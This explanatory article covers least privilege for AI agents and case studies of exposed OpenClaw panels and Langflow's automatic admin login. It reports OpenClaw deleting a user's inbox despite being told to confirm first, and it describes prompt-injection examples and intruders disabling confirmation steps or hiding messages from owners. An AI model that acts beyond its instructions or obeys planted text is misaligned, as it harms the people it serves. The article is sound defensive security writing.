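# Least privilege for AI agents: limiting tools, credentials and admin consoles, and what happened where the limits were missing

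## Agents, tools, credentials and the principle of least privilege

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, sending an email or changing a database. Many tools connect to an outside service, which normally requires a credential, meaning a password, key or other secret that proves who is calling. An admin console is the web page or programming interface where people choose an agent's tools, write its standing instructions and store its credentials.

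*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 such tools that appeared in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) between November 2024 and February 2026. MCP is a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A growing share of these tools make changes instead of only looking up information.

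Each tool also gives an agent a way to do damage if the model makes a mistake or an outsider steers it. The standard safeguard in computer security is least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The rule is half a century old, and national cyber agencies now recommend it for agents. In a series of incidents in 2025 and 2026, however, an agent's tools, credentials or console gave far more access than the work needed, or required no login at all.

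### One request, step by step

Surapani and colleagues give the example of a very simple agent, a calendar assistant that an employee asks to summarize the week's meetings.

1. The software that hosts the agent sends the model the employee's request, along with a description of each available tool and the inputs it takes.
2. The model replies with a structured call: the name of the calendar tool and the dates to look up.
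3. The host software runs the call. It takes the employee's calendar credential from storage and attaches it to a request to the calendar service.
4. The calendar service checks the credential, checks that it covers reading this calendar, and sends back the week's entries.
5. The host software adds those entries to the text the model is working from. The model then writes the summary or calls another tool.

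The model only proposes a call to the calendar, and ordinary software carries it out, so something other than the model can block the call before it runs. Surapani and colleagues emphasize this step, distinguishing a model's decision to use a tool from permission to use it.

The calendar service makes two checks in step 4. The first is authentication, which establishes who is making the request. The service recognizes the credential as one it issued to the assistant on this employee's behalf. The second is authorization, which determines whether that caller may take the requested action. If the assistant tried to delete Thursday's meeting with a read-only credential, it would pass authentication but fail authorization. An agent can pass both checks while doing something the employee never asked for, because neither check compares the action with the employee's instructions.

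The credential in this example is a token, which a service issues to a program. Anyone who holds a token can usually use it, so a calendar token that ends up in a log file will usually work for anyone who reads the log. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warn in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post, that people often leave tokens and keys unprotected in places like log files.

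A token's scope is the set of resources and operations it allows, such as reading one employee's calendar without changing it. Many services issue scoped tokens through OAuth, the common standard that lets a user authorize one service to act on another with a limited token instead of a password. The fixed keys that services have long given programmers allow broad access to whatever the service offers, and they often stay valid for a long time.

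### Who granted the power

Two separate decisions let the assistant read that calendar. Someone gave the model a calendar tool, with permissions that limit which calls it can make. Someone also stored a token, whose scope limits which requests the calendar service will accept. Both decisions required configuration rights, the power to change an agent's instructions, tools, permissions or safety settings. The employee who wants a summary needs to be able to use the agent but doesn't need configuration rights.

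A strict limit in one place does not make up for a loose one elsewhere. Suppose an assistant's calendar tool can only read entries, but the token it uses can also delete them. The meetings are safe as long as the agent can reach the token only through that tool. If the agent also has a tool that runs any command on the machine where the token is stored, it can use the token to delete meetings, even though the calendar tool is still read-only.

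Anyone with configuration rights can undo both the tool permissions and the token's limits. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates the problem with an imaginary user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could ever get at file X, one has to check O'Hara's current access, then whether O'Hara may change the file's access settings, then whether O'Hara may change who may change them, and so on up. With an agent, that chain includes the admin console. Someone who has no access to the calendar but can edit the assistant's instructions may be able to make the assistant fetch it.

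Access can also widen without an attacker. Owners may approve an assistant for calendars and later give it access to email, then files, then payments. No new code is released, so nothing prompts a new review. Surapani and colleagues would require fresh approval each time someone adds a tool.

Role separation divides powers among people or agents so that none can both request and approve, or both act and change its own limits. For instance, an employee might request access to the payroll calendar for the assistant, but only a colleague can grant it. Saltzer and Schroeder called a closely related idea "separation of privilege" and compared it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which takes two keys. If different people hold the keys, one person's mistake or dishonesty is not enough to open the box.

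### The rule as Saltzer and Schroeder wrote it

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) lists least privilege as one of eight design principles. It says that programs and users should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The principle also reduces the number of powerful programs that can interact in unintended ways, and leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine after a misuse. It is useful even without an attacker, because a model that misreads a request can delete the wrong file.

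Least privilege needs to be combined with two other principles on the list, fail-safe defaults and complete mediation. Fail-safe defaults means starting from no access and adding permissions, instead of starting from full access and listing exceptions. This is safer because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which somebody reports, while a mistake in a list of exceptions tends to let something through unnoticed. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object and being wary of reusing earlier results. An agent that gets broad approval at the start of a session and then works for an hour is relying on an earlier check in this way.

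Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as laws. If a design breaks one, they advised reviewing it carefully to see whether there is a real problem.

### The confused deputy

Besides how much access a program has, it matters on whose behalf the program uses it. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" about a program that mixed up whom it was acting for. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

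Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, so Tymshare gave it permission to write in the system directory that held the statistics file and the billing records. One customer named the billing file to receive the debugging notes. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing information.

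The compiler had what Hardy called "authority stemming from two sources": the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. It could not specify which authority it was using for a particular write. The obvious fixes do not work well. A rule against writing to that directory might block a customer with a legitimate reason to put output there. A rule protecting only the billing file would leave out the directory's other sensitive files, and the directory would gain more. It bothered Hardy that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler one more permission.

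Tymshare first added a way for a program to declare which authority it was using, but soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could give it one for the billing file only if the customer already had one.

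A confused deputy is a program with high access that someone without that access can manipulate. A calendar assistant fits this description well because it holds an employee's token and reads text from anyone who can send the employee an invitation.

### Why the rule is harder to apply to agents

An agent's "least set of privileges" is hard to define, even when no outsider is involved. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare agents with phone apps. An app generally does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and an analyst can check the list against the code. An agent has only a request in ordinary language to work from, and that request can be about anything.

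In their example, a user tells a browser agent to post a comment saying the job is finished on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The permissions should change, but the agent's working text now includes whatever other people wrote on the page, so using that text to work out the new permissions is risky. Wiping it and starting again is safe but loses useful context.

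Ordinary scopes are too coarse to enforce least privilege for agents. Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope for reading files cannot specify which documents the task concerns or indicate that the task is over.

An agent also chooses its steps while it runs, so developers are tempted to give it every tool and credential it might need. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent with broad instructions may try several ways to reach its goal, and that if it also has broad access, one of those ways can delete a whole dataset or codebase. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed" (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the replies, but it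 was still inviting comments and had no finished guide, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the page's term for "Super Intelligence").

An agent can start with narrow permissions and ask a person whenever it needs more. This works for rare, serious steps, but people who see the same prompt all day for routine ones learn to click "allow" without reading it. NIST compares this to attacks that flood someone with login notifications until they approve one.

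Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an agent reads and that the agent then follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may obey. Real tools have also acted on text written by outsiders, including connectors for the database service Supabase and the code host GitHub.

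The title refers to an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent this because database software can treat what a visitor types strictly as data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts what comes next from all the text it is given, whoever wrote it. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem. Tymshare could repair its compiler, but someone who deploys an agent has to assume that an attacker may gain use of its tools, and choose them with that in mind.

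Developers can train models to rank their operator's instructions above text from third parties, and Surapani and colleagues accept that this makes models less likely to obey planted text. An attack can still succeed, though, and an attacker can keep trying. Developers also cannot train agents to ignore every instruction they read, because an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. Similarly, if an agent reads on the page for issue 745 that the issue depends on another, it should cover both in its summary. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a helpful adjustment from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have poor means of determining either.

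David C likes a simple rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The rule is sound, but taken literally it would prevent a calendar assistant from doing much after it reads an invitation, since strangers can send them. Most useful agents need finer-grained limits.

### Five levels of limitation

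Surapani and colleagues define least privilege for agents at five levels. Suppose the employee now wants the assistant to summarize the week's meetings and email the summary to her team. Reasonable limits might look like this:

| Level | What it controls | Setting for the calendar assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model sees | Reading the calendar and sending email; no personnel records, payments or deletion |
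| Invocation | Whether the current step may call a tool | One email, only after reading the calendar |
| Argument | What a call may contain | Dates in this week; recipients on the team |
| Data | How much of the result returns to the model | Titles, times and agendas, without dial-in codes or private notes |
| Delegation | What the agent may pass to another agent | A translating agent gets the finished summary and no token |

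In the original example, one of the week's invitations contains a line asking for the employee's salary information to be sent to an outside address. The assistant takes this for an instruction and proposes to look up her salary, then send an email. Software outside the model refuses both calls because the employee asked only for a summary, and the permissions for that task cover only reading the calendar. The software would refuse them even if nobody recognized the line as an attack, which is an advantage over filters that search for suspicious wording.

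The emailed version of the task is harder to protect. The assistant now needs the email tool, so the tool inventory no longer blocks the message, and the limit on recipients has to block it instead. If the planted line asked the assistant to put the dial-in codes in the summary, all the recipients would be legitimate, and only the limit on data would help. None of the five levels would stop a planted line that only made the summary wrong.

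Surapani and colleagues conclude that a deployment needs checks in several places. A check at the email service finds a valid token and an outside address, and cannot distinguish this message from one the employee wanted. A check inside the agent's software can record that the address came from an invitation, but a second agent that calls the email service directly will bypass that check.

Tight limits block legitimate work, add delay and take effort to write. Surapani and colleagues want researchers to measure these drawbacks alongside the attacks that a method prevents. Limits on individual calls also don't control what an agent can infer by combining results. An assistant with proper access to a person's calendar, location, email and contacts can infer relationships that none of the four reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits such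 combinations to what the task requires.

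## OpenClaw control panels left open to the internet, 2026

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that people install on their own computers and message through apps such as WhatsApp, Signal and Discord. It can manage an inbox and calendar, browse the web, edit files and run commands on the machine. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. It appears in the earliest security reports as Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, it became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw by the end of that week, according to *OpenClaw in the Wild* by Censys, a company that scans the public internet.

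OpenClaw's gateway stays running and connects the model to all these services. Its owner manages it from a web page called the control panel. Clawdbot's *Security*, the project's own documentation from late January 2026, lists what the gateway keeps on disk: WhatsApp login data, tokens for chat services, keys for the companies that supply the model, and transcripts of past sessions, which can include private messages and pasted passwords. Anyone who gets into the panel can use the agent and change its configuration.

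### What Jamieson O'Reilly found

In January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester who founded the firm DVULN, found hundreds of these panels reachable from the public internet. MITRE (2026), a US nonprofit that maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, investigated the case and dates it to 25 January. O'Reilly could read the credentials for connected applications in the agent's configuration file. He could also type into the panel's chat window and get the agent to use its skills, which are add-ons for operating other software. This gave him root access, meaning unlimited rights, inside the agent's container, a package that keeps a program separate from the rest of the computer. The container did not restrict the use of most of the credentials, because they work from anywhere.

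None of this required prompt injection. When a gateway accepts someone as the owner, it passes that person's messages to the model as the owner's. A model that ignored every instruction planted in emails and web pages would still have followed O'Reilly's instructions.

According to O'Reilly, quoted in Krebs on Security (2026), an intruder could also read the agent's message history, which covers every connected app and includes months of private conversations and attachments. They could write to the owner's contacts as the owner, or send data out through the agent's existing connections, where it would look like normal traffic. The intruder could also hide messages from the owner and change the agent's replies before the owner saw them. That undermines any safeguard that relies on the owner noticing something odd, because the owner mostly learns what the agent is doing from those replies.

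Even after the owner closes the panel, a copied key keeps working until someone replaces it. Clawdbot's documentation therefore tells owners who suspect a break-in to change the gateway password and the keys for their model providers.

### Why outside requests looked local

Many programs apply looser checks to requests from their own machine, on the assumption that the sender is already logged in there. OpenClaw's gateway normally required the owner's approval before a new browser or phone could connect, but it automatically approved new connections from its own machine.

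The shortcut fails when the owner puts the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives web traffic and forwards it to another program. People use one to add encryption, for example, or to reach a home computer while they are out. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, every request it forwards arrives from that machine, including requests from strangers. The proxy usually attaches the original sender's address, but the gateway used that address only if the owner had listed the proxy as trusted. Otherwise, the gateway could treat a request from anyone on the internet as if it came from the owner's computer.

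O'Reilly both reported the problem and wrote the fix, a code change dated 26 January and titled *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy* (O'Reilly, 2026). In it, O'Reilly explains that the old behavior could bypass login and approve new devices automatically. The gateway no longer treats a request as local if it appears to have been forwarded by a proxy the owner has not listed. The finished version, credited to orlyjamie (O'Reilly's username) and Steinberger, also rejects such requests if login is disabled, and logs a warning with configuration instructions for the owner.

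The same assumption turned up elsewhere in OpenClaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) describes a plugin for the messaging service BlueBubbles that accepted any request that appeared to be local without checking the password, so outsiders could insert messages if the plugin was behind a proxy. Like Hardy's compiler at Tymshare, the proxy let whoever used it act with its own privileges. Even without a proxy, trusting local requests was risky. Before version 2026.1.20, any program on the owner's machine could rewrite the gateway's configuration without logging in, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-25593* (2026).

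### The default network setting

By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepted connections only from its own machine, according to the project's documentation from late January. It refused connections if the owner had set no token or password, and the setup program created a token even for local use. Censys describes the same local default and says the project advised people to use an encrypted tunnel for remote access. Some guides nevertheless blame the default settings, including OpenClaw Hub's unofficial *Security Checklist*, which claims that the gateway accepts connections from every network unless the owner changes this.

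OpenClaw's *Security*, in a copy from October 2026, describes one exception: container images are open to the network by default, and owners should require a login. If containers already behaved this way in January, both accounts are partly right.

A local-only default does not protect a gateway behind a proxy on the same machine, because the requests the proxy forwards reach the gateway as local connections. An owner could keep that default, add a proxy for convenience and open the panel to everyone. OpenClaw did have a login, whereas Langflow, a tool for building agents, automatically logged users in as administrators. But OpenClaw's login protected the panel only if the gateway correctly distinguished local connections from remote ones.

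### How many panels were exposed

Published counts of exposed OpenClaw control panels rose from hundreds to about 245,000 within four months. Most of these counts include any panel that a scanner could reach and recognize, even if it required a login. Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* distinguishes panels that are merely reachable from those that open without valid credentials, and treats only the latter as dangerous.

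The early figures come from O'Reilly's search and from the security vendor Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide*. Censys counted web pages labelled as the panel. In *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, João Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, counted installations over nearly two weeks. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes a running total that was updated every 15 minutes. SiliconANGLE (2026) and HEAL Security reported that total at different times. The largest figure is in ClawSpiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026), an unsigned news page.

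| Count | Date in 2026 | Unit and method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | About 25 January | Reachable panels in one researcher's search | MITRE |
| Over 900 | Late January | Exposed gateways, on a vendor's blog | Xcitium |
| 21,639 | 31 January | Pages that identified themselves as the panel | Censys |
| Over 30,000 | 27 January to 8 February | Installations over the whole period | Cruz |
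| 28,663 | 9 February | Internet addresses with a panel, in 76 countries | SiliconANGLE |
| About 42,900 | After 9 February | Internet addresses, in 82 countries | HEAL Security |
| About 245,000 | May | Publicly accessible servers, method unclear | ClawSpiral |

The figures are not directly comparable. Several installations can share an address, and Çelebi (2026) reports 40,214 installations on the 28,663 addresses in SecurityScorecard's scan. Accounts of O'Reilly's total also differ, from "hundreds" in MITRE's to over 1,800 on the personal blog HackingPassion. According to the same blog, eight had no login at all. That is weak evidence for the exact share of panels without a login, but it is consistent with Censys's finding that most of the panels it saw still required a token.

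Censys's count of OpenClaw installations online rose from around 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. The count is better evidence of how fast people were putting OpenClaw online than of how many agents a stranger could have taken over. SecurityScorecard's Jeremy Turner observed that such counts usually fall after the first scan as owners install fixes, but this one kept rising because more people were adopting the software.

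A panel with a login page is still at risk, because a single software flaw may let someone past it. SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of the installations it observed as vulnerable to flaws that let an outsider run commands. HEAL Security reports that 78% of exposed installations ran versions that predate the OpenClaw name, so their owners had not yet installed the fixes released on 29 January. ClawSpiral's much larger figure appears alongside a report of four further flaws, which the security company Cyera disclosed in April and the project has since fixed. That figure deserves less weight than the others, because the page does not explain how it was calculated.

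### Safety settings within an intruder's reach

One flaw that the January release fixed, CVE-2026-25253, let an outsider change the agent's settings and switch off the step in which the agent asks its owner before doing something risky. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected. According to GitLab's advisory, the flaw has a severity of 8.8 out of 10 and also worked on installations that accepted connections only from their own machine.

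A confirmation step is meant to limit the damage when the agent makes a mistake or someone else gains control of it, but it does little against an intruder who can turn it off first. A safety setting therefore must not be changeable through the channel it guards. If confirmation protects against dangerous requests in the chat, neither a chat message nor the agent itself should be able to disable it. Changing it should require a separate login or, where the stakes are high, a second person. The same applies to edit rights on Google's and Amazon's hosted agent platforms.

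OpenClaw broke this rule in several places during 2026:

- A user with permission to send messages, but not to approve commands, could approve a waiting command by typing in the chat. Version 2026.2.2 fixed this, according to Miggo's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h*.
- The same kind of user could change the list of people allowed to contact the agent, a change reserved for administrators. OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026) gives version 2026.3.24 as the fix.
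- A model under the influence of prompt injection could change protected settings through the gateway's own configuration functions, as Snyk, a security company, records.

In the first case, the gateway checked the user's permission when a request to approve a command came in directly, but when the request came through a chat command, the gateway made it with its own higher privileges. Similarly, in the second case, the gateway did not check the user's permissions again once the request was inside. In both cases the gateway was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. More login checks would not have helped, because these users had logged in properly.

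Some owners rely on instructions to the model, which are a weaker safeguard than a setting. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting her inbox anyway. According to Krebs on Security, she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her instruction was only more text for the model to take into account. If the email tool had been unable to delete anything without her approval, she would only have had to reject a few approval requests.

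In a May 2026 copy of their documentation, OpenClaw's maintainers describe approval prompts as an aid to the owner, not a barrier between hostile users. By default, commands ran on the owner's machine without any prompt, which the maintainers called intentional. Anyone who controlled the gateway of such an installation could therefore run commands without first having to switch off confirmation. Steinberger argues in OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* that the software is for one trusted person per agent, and that anyone who shares an agent also shares its access.

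That position is reasonable for someone using the agent alone, but it does not solve the problem of the open panels. There, the gateway gave a stranger the access meant for the one trusted user, and no other safeguard kept the stranger out of the machine. A design that relies on a single trusted user needs a very reliable way to recognize that user.

### Demonstrations and criminal use

O'Reilly's work was a demonstration, and PromptRiskDB's copy of MITRE's case record, *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, classes it as an exercise. MITRE's February report also labels the theft of credentials from an agent's configuration "demonstrated". It uses "realized" for two other techniques, poisoned software and extracting data through an agent's tools.

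MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) records that on 3 February the US cybersecurity agency CISA put exploitation of the vulnerability at the proof-of-concept stage. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reported "no confirmed widespread exploitation". Both are early assessments and don't rule out unnoticed or later attacks.

Claims that attackers broke into these systems need care. OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, asserts that researchers confirmed active exploitation, with data breaches in several countries. Çelebi writes that hackers compromised more than 28,000 systems. That figure matches SecurityScorecard's count of addresses with a reachable panel, but finding a panel does not show that anyone broke into it.

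In two reported cases, criminals used OpenClaw but did not get in through an open OpenClaw panel. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operation that broke into more than 900 systems through a flaw in other software. The operator used OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Code to help run it. Krebs on Security describes another case, in which an attacker slipped OpenClaw into an official update of the coding assistant Cline. The update installed the agent on thousands of computers, with full system access and without the owners' consent.

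### Login and roles in late 2026

By October 2026 the project had closed the route O'Reilly found and made several related mistakes harder to make. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, a gateway that is open to other machines will not start unless the owner has configured a login. It also refuses blank passwords and the sample ones in the documentation. A gateway protected by a token or password now rejects requests that come through an unlisted proxy on the same machine, even if the owner set up that proxy.

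A user's permissions determine what they can do after logging in. The July 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* lists separate permissions for reading, giving the agent work and approving commands. Only an administrator can change the configuration, including through commands in the chat. A device that asks for more access than it already has must be approved again.

Owners can combine these permissions into named roles. In the documentation's example, a guest can view other people's sessions and start new ones, but only in a sandbox, an isolated space that limits what the agent's commands can reach. A maintainer can also approve commands but cannot change the configuration. A role limits a person's permissions even if they log in by a route that would otherwise grant more. If an administrator changes a person's role, the gateway closes that person's connections immediately.

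These limits protect an ordinary installation less than the list suggests. OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* explains that the role limits apply only if the owner configures them. The gateway's programming interface also gives full administrator rights to anyone who presents the shared token or password, even if the request specifies narrower rights. A single leaked secret therefore lets someone both use the agent and change its configuration. The maintainers acknowledge this and recommend separate gateways for people who do not trust each other.

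OpenClaw also gives agents broad access to tools by default. Its recommended locked-down configuration, from July 2026, turns off automation, file access and commands, and owners then restore the tools each agent needs. This is close to least privilege, but owners have to opt in. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, added a credential store and a sandbox for untrusted code. It did not encrypt the stored credentials, and it left the sandbox off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register.

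Steinberger counts 1,309 security reports about OpenClaw between 10 January and 30 April 2026, of which the maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. In September the security firm Trail of Bits completed an audit that confirmed 24 flaws, two of them of high severity and none critical. The maintainers have fixed all the flaws that required action, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026).

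Several of the audit's findings concern what happens well after login. Permissions sometimes got lost as an agent passed a request through several steps, and what the gateway checked at the start was not always what the agent later used. The audit also pointed to long-running agents, because when an administrator withdraws someone's access, the gateway has to apply the change to tasks already under way. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires this too.

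## Langflow's automatic administrator login

Langflow, a free tool for building AI agents, left its login off by default until some time in 2026. Developers build an agent in its visual editor by connecting boxes that stand for a model, a prompt, a tool or a database. The Langflow server runs the resulting "flow" whenever a user or another program calls it. IBM now publishes Langflow and its security bulletins. By May 2025 the tool had nearly 60,000 users on GitHub, according to SC Media's *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list*.

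### What the server holds

A flow that answers customers' emails needs a key for the model, a password for the customer database and a token for the mailbox. The server needs these credentials and those for every other flow it runs, so an intruder who takes it over can get into many outside services at once. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), a report by a company that gathers attack data from its users' machines, lists model credentials, internal knowledge bases and database connections among the things an intruder could reach. A server on a rented cloud machine may also hold credentials for the cloud account.

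Langflow encrypts the credentials it stores, according to its documentation page *API keys and authentication*. Encryption protects the credentials if someone steals a copy of the database, but it does much less against someone who controls the server, because the server has to decrypt a credential to use it. By default, the secret key that encrypts the credentials also signs the tokens that show a user has logged in. CrowdSec describes a flaw, fixed in version 1.7.1, that let outsiders read this key. Anyone with the key could forge an administrator's token.

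Deleting a credential from Langflow does not cancel it. The owner has to do that with the service that issued it.

Langflow often runs on machines that nobody set up to protect secrets. Cal-CSIC's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability Identifed in LangFlow*, an advisory from California's state cybersecurity center, mentions developers' workstations, internal servers and cloud machines that wider networks may reach. CrowdSec adds that developers, not a security team, usually manage the servers, and that a server often starts as an internal prototype and later gets a public internet address.

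### How the automatic login worked

Anyone who opened the editor on a default installation became a "superuser", Langflow's term for an administrator, without entering a password. This saved a step for a developer working alone on a laptop, and it removed little protection because the developer already controlled the machine.

Langflow's *API keys and authentication*, in the older documentation for version 1.10.0, explains how automatic login lasted so long. Before version 1.5, programs could also call the server without logging in. Version 1.5 could require a key from them, but it had a bypass, on by default, so that existing setups would keep working. Version 1.6 turned the bypass off but left the editor's automatic login on. The maintainers announced that a future release would turn that off too. In the meantime, the key requirement added little protection on an exposed server, because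 the editor signed visitors in as administrators, who could create keys.

In a bulletin published on 2 July 2026, IBM treated the automatic login as a vulnerability in its own right and rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. According to IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026), anyone who could reach the server over the network could obtain an administrator token valid for 365 days. The flaw affected versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, and IBM fixed it in 1.10.1.

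Four weaknesses combined here. The most obvious is that the server did not authenticate requests, so it could not distinguish its developer from any other caller.

The server also gave every caller the highest role, so even a colleague with a good reason to run one flow could change all of them. It could instead have signed unknown visitors in as ordinary users, whose keys don't give access to other people's flows.

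The token's lifetime was a third weakness. A token obtained from the automatic login on 1 July 2026 could work until the following summer, even after the owner closed that login, unless the owner also invalidated the token. By contrast, someone who signs in to Langflow with a password today gets a token that lasts an hour by default, within a session that can be renewed for seven days. Six national cyber agencies recommended short-lived credentials for agents in May 2026, but these would not have helped much while the automatic login was open, because a caller could have asked for another token.

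The automatic login was meant for development, but nothing restricted it to the developer's own machine. When a team moved a prototype to a shared server, the automatic login stayed on. The documentation did tell owners to turn it off and never to expose the server directly to the internet.

Running Langflow only on a laptop was not completely safe either, because a browser on the laptop can reach a server that the rest of the internet cannot. Langflow's default settings let any website send requests to the server from a visitor's browser and include the visitor's login. IBM warned that, combined with the automatic login, this could let a website steal a token from someone who merely visited it.

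### Six flaws on the US government's exploited list

CISA adds flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog "based on evidence of active exploitation", according to a June 2026 bulletin (CISA, 2026). A listing therefore means there is evidence of real attacks, whereas a severity score estimates how bad an attack could be. The listing does not show how many attacks succeeded or who the victims were.

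CrowdSec counted six Langflow flaws in the catalog as of 27 August 2026. Public vulnerability databases reproduce CISA's entries for all six. In table order, the database pages are GCVE's *CVE-2025-3248*, GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), thrunt's *Langflow Origin Validation Error Vulnerability*, NVD's *CVE-2026-55255*, CIRCL's *CVE-2026-0770* and NVD's *CVE-2026-9198 Detail*. The deadline is the date by which US federal agencies had to act.

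| Listed | Deadline | Flaw | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2025 | 26 May 2025 | CVE-2025-3248 | Login on a function that could run code |
| 25 March 2026 | 8 April 2026 | CVE-2026-33017 | Login and a sandbox for code in public flows |
| 21 May 2026 | 4 June 2026 | CVE-2025-34291 | Limits on which websites could use a visitor's login |
| 7 July 2026 | 10 July 2026 | CVE-2026-55255 | A check that users run only their own flows |
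| 21 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | CVE-2026-0770 | A barrier against functions from untrusted sources |
| 4 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | CVE-2026-9198 | Login before administrator access, and a barrier against running code |

The first and last entries involve the same function, which was supposed to check a user's code but could also run it. The maintainers' 2025 fix required a login, but on a default installation the automatic login gave everyone administrator tokens, so the requirement stopped nobody. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) states that this combination affected all default deployments whose code-checking function was open to the network. In August, CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*, a government alert, also reported attacks on it.

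A different default would have done less to prevent the other attacks. The March 2026 flaw was in a feature for public flows, which people are meant to be able to run without an account. The flaw listed in May let a malicious web page act through its visitor's existing login. The one listed on 7 July mattered mainly on servers with several accounts, whose owners had already followed the advice to require a login. It was an authorization failure, because those servers did not check whether a flow belonged to the user who ran it.

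### How fast attackers moved

Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed attackers exploiting the March 2026 flaw within about 20 hours of its disclosure. CISA added the flaw to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March, five days after the flaw's public record appeared, and gave federal agencies another two weeks to address it. An agency running Langflow that took all the time allowed would have been open to attack for nearly three weeks.

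The date of the fix is a little unclear. The record names version 1.9.0 as the fix, and CrowdSec dates that version to 14 April, six days after CISA's deadline. But the record also links to the earlier version 1.8.2 as a patch, so owners probably had a fix by the deadline.

CISA gave agencies three weeks to deal with the first Langflow flaw, two weeks for each of the next two and three days for each of the last three. The entries from July and August cite a newer directive on prioritizing updates by risk. Three days is still longer than 20 hours, so a fast patch cannot be the only protection for a server that strangers can reach.

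Other Langflow flaws went unexploited for longer, at least as far as anyone noticed:

- The combination with the automatic login appeared in IBM's bulletin on 2 July 2026. SecurityWeek dates its disclosure to 17 July, when the public record came out, and reports that someone published working attack code about a week later. CISA listed it on 4 August, 33 days after the bulletin.
- The flaw that exposed Langflow's secret key became public on 20 March. CrowdSec saw the first attempt on 19 August, five weeks after someone added the flaw to a popular scanning tool. By the end of the month 275 internet addresses had tried it.
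- CISA listed the website flaw in May 2026, although The Hacker News (2026) mentions a report on it from December 2025.

CrowdSec cautions that its numbers are attempts, not confirmed break-ins, and that one attacker can use many addresses. Most of the activity came in a four-day burst from rented cloud machines. CrowdSec thinks the attackers may have been collecting keys for later use. If so, an owner who updates Langflow but keeps the old secret key is still at risk, and CrowdSec advises changing the key after the update.

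The evidence about what attackers did in 2025 is firmer. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys told SC Media that attackers had used the first listed flaw to take remote control of servers and install cryptocurrency-mining programs. Mining uses only the server's computing power, but an intruder who can install a mining program can usually also copy the credentials.

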